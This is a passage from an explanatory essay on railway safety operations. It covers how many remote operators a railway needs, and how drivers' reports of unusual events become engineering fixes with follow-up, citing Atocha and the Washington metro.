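$$k = \frac{n}{1 + W/t}$$

rounded up, as long as $W$ is a multiple of $t$. If 12 trains each need 15 minutes and the longest acceptable wait is 30 minutes, the railway needs four operators. On a quiet day it could manage with one, as the earlier example of ten trains and one operator shows.

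Paying people for work they rarely have to do is expensive, unless they have other jobs that don't become urgent in the same failure. A railway can also run fewer trains, as the controllers at Atocha demanded, or make the trains need less help, as Waymo tried to do with its cars after the San Francisco power cut. The formula gives a minimum because it assumes every train needs the same amount of time and nobody on board has a medical emergency.

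### Turn reports into design changes

A report of something unusual protects the next train only if the railway acts on it. The common safety method partly provides for this. Companies must maintain the hazard record after a system enters service. Anyone who finds during an assessment that a safety measure is inadequate must notify the company making the change. That company tells whoever is responsible for the measure, who must then warn the other users they know of. A fault found on one line can therefore lead to a correction on another.

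But this procedure starts from a known safety measure that doesn't work well enough, whereas a driver may only be able to say that the train felt strange on a bend. To make such a report useful, the railway has to give it to a named engineer who can inspect the track, order a temporary speed limit or change the design. The engineer should also tell the driver what they found, since people who never hear back have little reason to report again.

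The Washington metro's forgotten track circuit test shows that the engineer has to follow up on a recommendation. Somebody has to check, months later, that staff are using the new test or that the new part is on the trains.

Most reports will not reveal a real hazard. If one in 200 does and each takes two hours to examine, the railway spends 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one engineer's time, for every hazard it finds. That is worthwhile if the hazard could derail a train. Imposing a temporary speed limit for every vague report would be a far greater burden, so the engineer needs some freedom to decide that a report can wait, and will occasionally be wrong.
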